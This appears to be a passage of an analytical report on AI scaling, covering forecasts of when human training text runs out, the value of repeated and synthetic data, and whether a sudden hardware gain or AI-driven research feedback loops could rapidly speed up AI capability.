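Allowing for uncertainty in each number, the median estimate is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom. Because computation grows with the square of the data, the largest possible training run is uncertain by a factor of about 260.

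Filtering experiments suggest that only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is worth keeping. But developers can train on the same text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues count as up to a fivefold increase in data. These two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving about 400 trillion effective tokens, enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

They expect training sets to reach that size between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Their 2022 version put the limit for high-quality text at 2026, according to Fortune (2024), but developers have since learned to get more out of the text they have. The later date fits recent growth. If training computation grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level in mid-2025, it will reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in mid-2028.

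Some people in the industry think the shortage has already arrived. Fortune (2025) reports Elon Musk's claim that developers used up human training data in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that pretraining would end because we "have but one internet" (quoted in Tramel, 2026). The largest known training set in 2024 had only 15 trillion tokens, so Musk's claim is hard to accept for text in general, but it is more plausible for particular kinds of data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English as especially scarce.

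Finding more human text is difficult. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private posts and messages would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying ten million people to type all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### More tokens per weight

All these dates assume 20 tokens per weight, but many developers use more. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 214 tokens per weight, and *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the upper end of current practice at around 2,000.

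If a model is trained on r tokens per weight, a stock of D tokens supports a run of 6D²/r FLOP, so a higher ratio uses up the data at a lower level of computation. Villalobos and colleagues consider a fivefold increase in the ratio reasonable for leading models, and calculate that it would bring the shortage forward by a year, to runs of about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that typical sparse models would exhaust the stock with a tenth or less of the computation that dense models would use, if they need as many tokens for their total size as dense models do.

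Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 update of the forecast described in the previous section, reports that training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. With computation growing fivefold a year, training sets would grow only 2.2-fold if the ratio of tokens to weights were fixed, so the higher rate is consistent with a rising ratio. If the largest training sets kept growing 2.7-fold a year from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they passed 100 trillion in 2026. About that much text remains after four-fifths of the indexed web is filtered out, so leading developers may already be repeating much of their data.

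### Images, video and the 2030 estimate

The 2024 forecast adds images and video to the stock of text. Epoch AI estimates there are about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of online video, and counts each image or second as 22 tokens. It concludes that these sources could triple the available data and allow training runs ten times as large. But its central figures come to only 440 trillion tokens, which would not quite double the 500 trillion tokens of text and would allow runs about 3.5 times as large.

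The value of an image is very uncertain, with Epoch AI's estimates ranging from 2 to 290 tokens. It is also unclear how much video teaches a model about anything except video. Villalobos and colleagues point out that if most of the useful information is in the spoken words, a second of video is worth at most 4 or 5 tokens. All video together would then add no more than 50 trillion tokens.

After adjusting for quality and repeated passes, Epoch AI estimates that developers will have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens by 2030, enough for runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. (It also gives the range as 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion, which matches those FLOP figures better.) To show how the high end could come about, it starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video. It doubles the total for growth, removes 80% as low quality and trains on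 the rest ten times:

(2 + 4) × 2 × 0.2 × 10 = 24 quadrillion tokens

This treats the tenth pass as if it were as useful as the first. Experiments show that it is much less useful.

### What is a repeated token worth?

The standard reference on repeating training data is a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the study found that training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, that gains continue to about 16 passes, and that they end at around 40. The 2023 study's formula assumes that each extra pass helps less than the one before but never makes the model worse.

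Later experiments found that extra passes can do harm. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models for up to 16 passes and found that the loss eventually rises, because models overfit, learning details of the training text that don't apply elsewhere. In its simplest form, their correction adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = P × (extra passes) × N/U

Here U is the number of unique tokens and P is a constant fitted to the experiments. The penalty is worse for larger models and smaller datasets.

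*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared models trained on repeated text with models trained once on fresh text. In the second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. With up to 20 tokens per weight, counting repeats, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes. With 300 tokens per weight, this took about ten passes.

Five passes at that point are equivalent to three times the data, because the first pass counts in full and each of the other four counts half as much. Villalobos and colleagues' fivefold allowance is therefore too high for models trained at 20 tokens per weight. A threefold allowance would lower their effective stock to 240 trillion tokens and the largest run from 5 × 10^28 to under 2 × 10^28 FLOP. For models trained on many more tokens per weight, fivefold looks about right.

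Even when training data is repeated, extra computation can eventually stop being useful. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the best result from 500 million unique tokens came from a model with 164 million weights after 5.3 passes over the data. This took about 40 times the computation of a single pass with a model of the usual size for that much text. Within the range they studied, more computation made the result worse, whether it went into more passes or a larger model.

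That limit depends on how developers train. Lovelace and colleagues also used 500 million unique tokens, and their results kept improving at nearly eight times as much computation. With 2 × 10^19 FLOP, they got the best result by training a model with 2.2 billion weights for three passes through the data, and a clearly worse result with 700 million weights and ten passes. They also found that strong weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, cut the penalty for repeating data by about 70%.

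Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same 200 million tokens and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result from this approach. The amount of computation that data can support grows with the square of the amount of data, so a 5.17-fold gain would support runs about 27 times as large. However, the 5.17-fold estimate assumes unlimited computation, and the test used a tiny fraction of a real training set. Serving many models would also be expensive, but a single model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit. Other methods offer smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, estimate that randomly hiding parts of the text during training is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

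The experiments by Lovelace, Chai and Kim and their colleagues support the claim that developers can use extra computation to make up for a shortage of data. But the models in those experiments had at most a few billion weights, and exactly how much computation a frontier model would need to make up for a given amount of missing data is unknown.

### Text written by models

In early 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or over 36 trillion a year. The quality of such text is a bigger problem for training than the quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on model output produced increasingly uniform and unrealistic results, which is called model collapse. Mixing in human text reduced the problem. Synthetic data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers and discard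 the bad ones.

Making good synthetic text also takes computation. Epoch AI considers a model with N weights that writes training data for a successor trained with ten times as much computation. To write at the successor's level, the first model might have to reason step by step and generate ten tokens for each token of finished text. At 2N FLOP per generated token, that is 20N FLOP per finished token. The successor has √10 times as many weights, so training it on each finished token takes 6 × √10 × N FLOP, or about 19N.

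| Step, for each token of training data | Computation |
|---|---|
| Writing it | 20N FLOP |
| Learning from it | 19N FLOP |

Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the computation needed for a run, which is about five months of growth at the trend rate. A tenfold gain in hardware would then allow a run only five times larger. The calculation assumes that longer reasoning raises quality that much, but Epoch AI warns that this benefit usually levels off after one or two orders of magnitude of extra computation.

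### Tasks instead of text

Reinforcement learning needs far less human text than pretraining. Epoch AI reports an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers to generate trillions of tokens of attempts, or roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human one.

Developers can use extra computation here by making more attempts or longer ones, though generating them has the drawbacks described earlier. They also need tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because otherwise it has no better attempt to learn from. The answers must also be easy to check, so software with automatic tests is more suitable than essays. IEEE Spectrum reports that AI companies are investing billions in reinforcement learning environments, digital spaces where models can try out realistic tasks.

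A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the model already gained from pretraining. It predicts that natural text will run out around 2029 and that progress will slow sharply after that unless reinforcement learning creates new general abilities. Epoch AI cites some early evidence from 2025 for this concern but considers the question open. Models can also learn from test results and simulations, which contain information missing from their original text. If the concern is right, reinforcement learning would only postpone the effects of a text shortage.

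### How much of a jump could data absorb?

The next table shows how many passes developers would need to make through 100 trillion tokens of good text. The last column also applies to a sparse model that uses a tenth of its weights for each token, if it needs 20 tokens for every weight it has.

| Pretraining run, in FLOP | Passes at 20 tokens per weight | Passes at 200 tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|
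| 5 × 10^26 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 × 10^27 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 5 × 10^28 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 × 10^29 | 13 | 41 |

If training computation has kept to its trend, the largest runs are now near the second row. Perfect utilisation could increase a typical run's computation by at most 2.5 times, which would need only 1.6 times the data, so a data shortage would hardly reduce the value of that gain. A tenfold gain would require about four passes over the available text at 20 tokens per weight, and developers would still get much of the benefit. At 200 tokens per weight it would require 13 passes, past the point where repeated text loses half its value. A tenfold gain in 2028 would start from the third row, and text would be too scarce at either ratio unless synthetic data or images made up the difference.

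A shortage of data is therefore most likely to limit the gains from a hardware jump if the jump comes late in the decade and the extra computation goes into pretraining on text, especially in subjects with little good text. It would limit reinforcement learning on mathematics and software less, because computers can generate and check new attempts in those fields. Using a jump in capacity to run finished models would require no new training data.

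## Would a sudden gain in computation make AI more capable quickly?

If a hardware advance gave every AI developer ten times as much computing power overnight, and training computation then kept growing fivefold a year, developers would stay 17 months ahead of the old trend, but progress after the jump would be no faster than before. If there were no jump but training computation began to grow tenfold a year instead of fivefold, it would take over three years to get ten times ahead of the old trend, and the lead would keep doubling every year after that. A one-time hardware gain can speed up later growth only if it leads to further gains.

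Developers already absorb large increases in computing power. OpenAI's grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At that pace, a tenfold gain takes about 20 months.

### What would change at once

In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve customers and the other half for research and development. Extra chips would help with serving almost immediately, because a company could run ten times as many copies of its existing models, let them reason for longer, or have them make several attempts and keep the best.

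Running more copies of an AI model doesn't remove that model's weaknesses. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an economic model that separates efficiency from capability. Greater efficiency increases the amount of research that AI can do on a given stock of chips, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Extra chips work like greater efficiency, so they increase the amount of research AI can do without reducing that share. If people must still do a fifth of a job, even unlimited AI labour can make the job at most five times faster.

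AI developers would probably use most of the extra research computation for experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, took the research budgets of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from their stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of each released model from its training FLOP, the likely utilisation and the price of renting chips. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research computation and 12.3% of Z.ai's. OpenAI's share in 2024 was 9.6%, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the FLOP.

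OpenAI could therefore have made its final training runs several times larger in 2024 without new chips, by giving up experiments. It didn't, which suggests that it valued those experiments at least as much as extra scale. A developer with ten times the chips would probably divide them similarly between experiments and final runs.

Making a more capable model requires a new training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that a run takes about three months, on top of the time needed to find out which methods work.

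| Use of the extra chips | Earliest effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More copies of existing models | Almost at once | More work of the same quality |
| Longer reasoning, or several attempts | Almost at once | Better answers, with diminishing gains |
| More experiments | Weeks to months | Better methods for the next model |
| A larger training run | Three months or more | A more capable model |

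### How much capability does training computation buy?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = S(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a sets how steeply scores rise, and S is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Fitting C, D and a to 1,324 known scores makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

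Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, infer from Epoch AI's work that each 2.7-fold increase in training computation adds about 6.5 points to the index. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 15 points.

Better algorithms also make AI more capable. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training computation grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A tenfold hardware gain then equals 17 months of growth in training computation, but only ten months of ordinary progress in capability. For the 2.5-fold gain from perfect utilisation, the figures are seven months and four months.

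Ho and colleagues also link their scale to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Time horizons grow 7.6-fold a year by their formula, so ten months of progress would lengthen a one-hour horizon to between five and six hours. The link is only statistical, but it roughly indicates what a tenfold larger training run might achieve.

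Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) found a similar pattern in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, a study of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, ten times more training computation multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%. They attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to computation. Over the period, the computation behind the top model rose about 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in algorithms were worth a factor of 7.5.

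More computation doesn't guarantee a better model. Mertens and colleagues found that, even within one company, some models turned computation into test scores about 40 times as efficiently as others, a larger difference than the tenfold gain imagined here. Grok 4, which has the largest public estimate of training computation used in this report, scored 2.51 on Ho and colleagues' scale, level with OpenAI's o3 and below GPT-5's 2.65. Past models with more computation also had larger teams and better data behind them, so the statistics may overstate the effect of extra chips alone.

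It is unclear whether a larger model or more copies of the old one would do more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that imply one extra point on the index is worth 16 to 35% more copies. A model with ten times the training computation would then be worth 9 to 90 copies of its predecessor. It would also cost about three times as much to run, so for the same money it would be worth 3 to 28 copies. Running the old model on ten times as many chips would give 10 copies. The estimates combine two older studies that used different tasks, so they can't show which use is better.

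### The hardware-overhang argument

Computation could have a larger effect if computing power built up while developers were unable to turn it into capability, either because nobody had found the right method or because a law forbade it. If the obstacle then disappeared, developers could use all that hardware at once, and capability would rise sharply. This argument assumes that hardware keeps improving while AI does not, that the obstacle disappears suddenly, and that the new method works at full scale almost immediately.

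AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a five-year ban on AI progress that governments then lift completely. The size of the leap afterward would depend on spending during the ban. Epoch AI reports that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which compounds to 3.7-fold over five years, so a developer with an unchanged budget could train with 3.7 times the computation. Training computation usually grows fivefold a year, so that gain equals ten months of normal growth. Five years at the usual rate would have multiplied computation by 3,125, but most of that growth comes from larger budgets and longer training runs. Investors would have little reason to keep buying AI chips during the ban, since nobody could use them to advance AI.

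AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for past cases in a database of 135 technologies and in 21 of its own case studies. The nearest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Apart from a record in 1947, there was little progress until 1963, when a jet-powered car started two years of very rapid gains. Speeds still did not quite return to the old trend. In a discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the author adds that the US navy may have followed a similar pattern between the world wars, but that no other great power's navy did.

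He suggests several reasons why such leaps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers move to other fields, and the workers take longer to return. Makers of the main input also lose a customer, which matters more for AI chips than it did for jet engines. A commenter at AI Impacts objects that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computation, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This difference is real, but with computation getting cheaper at 30% a year, it supports a leap of months rather than years.

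OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024, are a recent example of the missing-method version. They could use extra computation to work through a problem at length before answering. In June 2024 the highest-scoring model in Ho and colleagues' published list was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.81. In September OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 2.16. At the trend rate, that increase would have taken almost eight months, but it took three. Epoch AI notes that other developers produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training computation. A new method can therefore produce a sudden gain on existing hardware, though in this case the gain was only about five months above trend.

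Few AI chips are idle today for another method of this kind to use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. Most of the rest was used for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show on social networks. Rental prices for GPUs rose about 30% in 2026 as supply tightened. If OpenAI took over every AI chip in the world, it would have seven to ten times as many, but it would have to outbid everyone else for them.

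### How often have technologies jumped?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, measures jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a technology had been improving by 2 units a year, reached 600 units, and five years later reached 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate. Since it took five, the jump counts as 95 years.

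AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found ten events that clearly put some technology more than a century ahead of its previous trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead. A large jump in one measure may not show up in another. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead, but there is no clear evidence of a similar jump in energy per dollar.

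About a third of the trends contained at least one of these very large, clear jumps. That share is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends in which they expected to find jumps. A reply to the forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities* also accepts that the figure does not measure how common jumps are overall. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarizes the same ten events.

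The computing examples were smooth by this standard. The rating of the best chess program never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet, the neural network that popularised deep learning, won a major competition in 2012. However, ten years is a very high threshold for AI, because training computation growing fivefold a year would increase almost ten-million-fold in that time. A leap of one or two years would matter a great deal but fall far below AI Impacts' threshold, so the study is better evidence against enormous jumps than against the smaller ones at issue here.

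Some events also made later progress faster. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discovery of a new family of materials in the 1980s, and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The record airspeed rose by 16 miles per hour a year before a 1956 flight, and by 129 afterwards. In both cases, scientists or engineers had found a new approach with plenty of room for improvement. More of an existing input, such as the same chips, is less likely to make later progress faster unless AI itself speeds up the next round of research.

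### Three feedback loops

Forethought describes three ways AI could improve AI. It could write better software, including training methods and synthetic data. It could design better chips and the equipment that makes them. With robots, it could help build more chips. Each improvement would produce more or better AI, which could then work on the next one.

The feedback loops have very different delays. Better software needs experiments and a training run, which take months. A new chip usually takes more than a year to design, and a new factory takes several years to build. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that fixed lags of a few years between AI research and technological progress would delay rapid progress but not prevent it. That may be true over a decade, but a loop that takes years to complete cannot produce a jump within a year.

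Forethought also estimates how far each loop could go before it reached physical limits.

| Source of improvement | Room for growth, in orders of magnitude | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Chip technology | 2 with today's kind of chip, 6 in total | Limits of CMOS, then Landauer's limit |
| Chip production, on Earth | 5 | Energy from sunlight |
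| Chip production, in space | A further 9 | All the energy of the sun |

The software figure starts from an estimate that a person's brain uses the equivalent of 10^24 FLOP to learn over a lifetime. Forethought assumes that OpenAI's GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, based on the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, training would be 5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. People also spend little of their lives in focused study, and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for these reasons, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of 12.

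The starting point is probably too high. On the trend described earlier, the largest training run in October 2026 would use nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If a model trained with that much computation could match a person, the gap with human learning would be 3.6 orders of magnitude instead of 5. The allowance for doing better than the brain is even less certain, because it alone spans a factor of a million.

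Forethought estimates how far chip production could grow before energy limits it. AI now uses an estimated 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. That share could rise a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could provide about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Together, these would allow chip production to grow by a factor of 300,000, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's energy in space would add a further factor of a billion.

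The limits add up to 12 orders of magnitude of possible improvement from software alone, rising to 18 with better chips, 23 with more chips on Earth, and 32 with space-based solar power. How quickly AI could approach them depends on the rate of progress. Software would take 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude if its efficiency tripled every year, and about two and a half years if it tripled every five weeks. Forethought itself warns that progress could slow long before it reached these limits.

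### Is the software loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without more people or more computation. Their condition is that

(return on research) × (research gained per point of capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return on research, which compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort, at 1 because efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the last term they use the 6.5 points mentioned above, because they assume that algorithms and training computation affect capability in the same way. The condition then holds if one extra point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared.

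At 9%, the product is about 0.6. A gain would still feed back into research, but each round would add only 0.6 times as much as the one before, on a log scale, so progress would not keep accelerating. If these numbers stayed constant, a tenfold gain in training computation would eventually raise effective compute to about 250 times what it would otherwise have been. That would take years, and bottlenecks in staff, data or experiments would probably stop the growth earlier.

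This conclusion depends heavily on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which algorithms and other software together improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. If so, the return on research would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to 7%, and the estimated 9% would already exceed it. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation going to its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

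Measurements of AI's help with research point upwards but differ widely:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Technical workers surveyed by METR, which tests AI systems | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Productivity gain reported for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times as many |

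The first two rows rely on people's own impressions. Counting lines of code exaggerates progress if AI makes code longer or easier to produce. According to system cards for recent models, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, AI beats people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem but seldom solves complex debugging problems. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that AI's help with research was perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing".

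*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions a much smaller gain that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve achieved, a 1% cut in the time needed to train a language model. At a fivefold annual rate, that equals about two days of growth. Other improvements of this kind are also limited. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that run each operation on a chip. If kernels already reach 50% of the possible efficiency, AI can at most double their speed. Such gains may cause a spurt of progress that ends when the easy improvements run out.

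Cunningham and colleagues collect evidence about software research, not chip design. Manufacturing times would limit the immediate benefit of AI in chip design. Halving the 16 months that OpenAI spent on its Jalapeño chip with AI's help would have saved eight months, but manufacturing and packaging would have taken just as long.

### Would computation hold research back?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. Millions of AI researchers might therefore speed up progress very little if they all had to share the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection, which Epoch AI had put forward, with a standard formula from economics:

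Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is computation and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, all relative to today. Forethought sets α, the weight on computation, at a half. The number ρ describes how easily labour and computation can replace each other. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the formula approaches

Y = α^(1/ρ) × K

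With ρ = −0.2 and K = 1, the limit is (1/2)^(−5), or 32, so even unlimited research labour could make progress only about 30 times as fast.

| ρ | Pace with 10× the labour | 1,000× | 1 million× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |

Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, it argued, a burst of progress from software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research.

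Forethought replies that factory data are a poor guide to AI research, because economists usually observe changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, while the argument concerns changes of many orders of magnitude. This is probably the strongest objection to any precise ceiling, whether low or high. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise their work to suit the inputs they have, which fast AI researchers might do in days or weeks.

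Labour in the formula measures the number of workers and ignores their skill. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. Forethought also suggests that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, because clever researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early. This argument rests mostly on conversations and intuition, so a sceptic could still accept the low ceiling.

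Better algorithms also allow more experiments on the same chips. The usual objection is that the important experiments are those near the size of the largest models, which grow as fast as the algorithms improve. Forethought points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computation, so developers can run fewer such experiments than before, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is good evidence that the number of large experiments doesn't strictly limit progress, but weaker evidence that it doesn't partly limit it, because the number of researchers was also growing two- to threefold a year.

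Whitfill and Wu tried to measure directly how well computation and research staff substitute for each other. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of research computation to staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. A strong shift towards the cheaper input would show that the two are good substitutes. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.6, which implies no ceiling on the progress possible from increasing one input alone. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computation, the elasticity was about zero, which implies that extra labour alone achieves nothing.

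The two results contradict each other, and the data are not enough to determine which is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research computation was always a third of the computation in released models. Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research computation as on final runs. An error in the assumed ratio could change the estimates only if the true ratio varied.

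Forethought guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, computation hardly limits the early stages of a software boom but may well limit the later ones. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training computation by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year. Even a gain of five orders of magnitude would be far larger than any hardware gain considered so far.

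If computation holds research back, extra chips become more valuable as AI takes over the research. With ρ = −0.2 and today's research labour, ten times the computation would speed up software progress only 2.8 times, because labour would soon become the constraint. With a million times as much labour, the same increase in computation would speed up progress more than eightfold.
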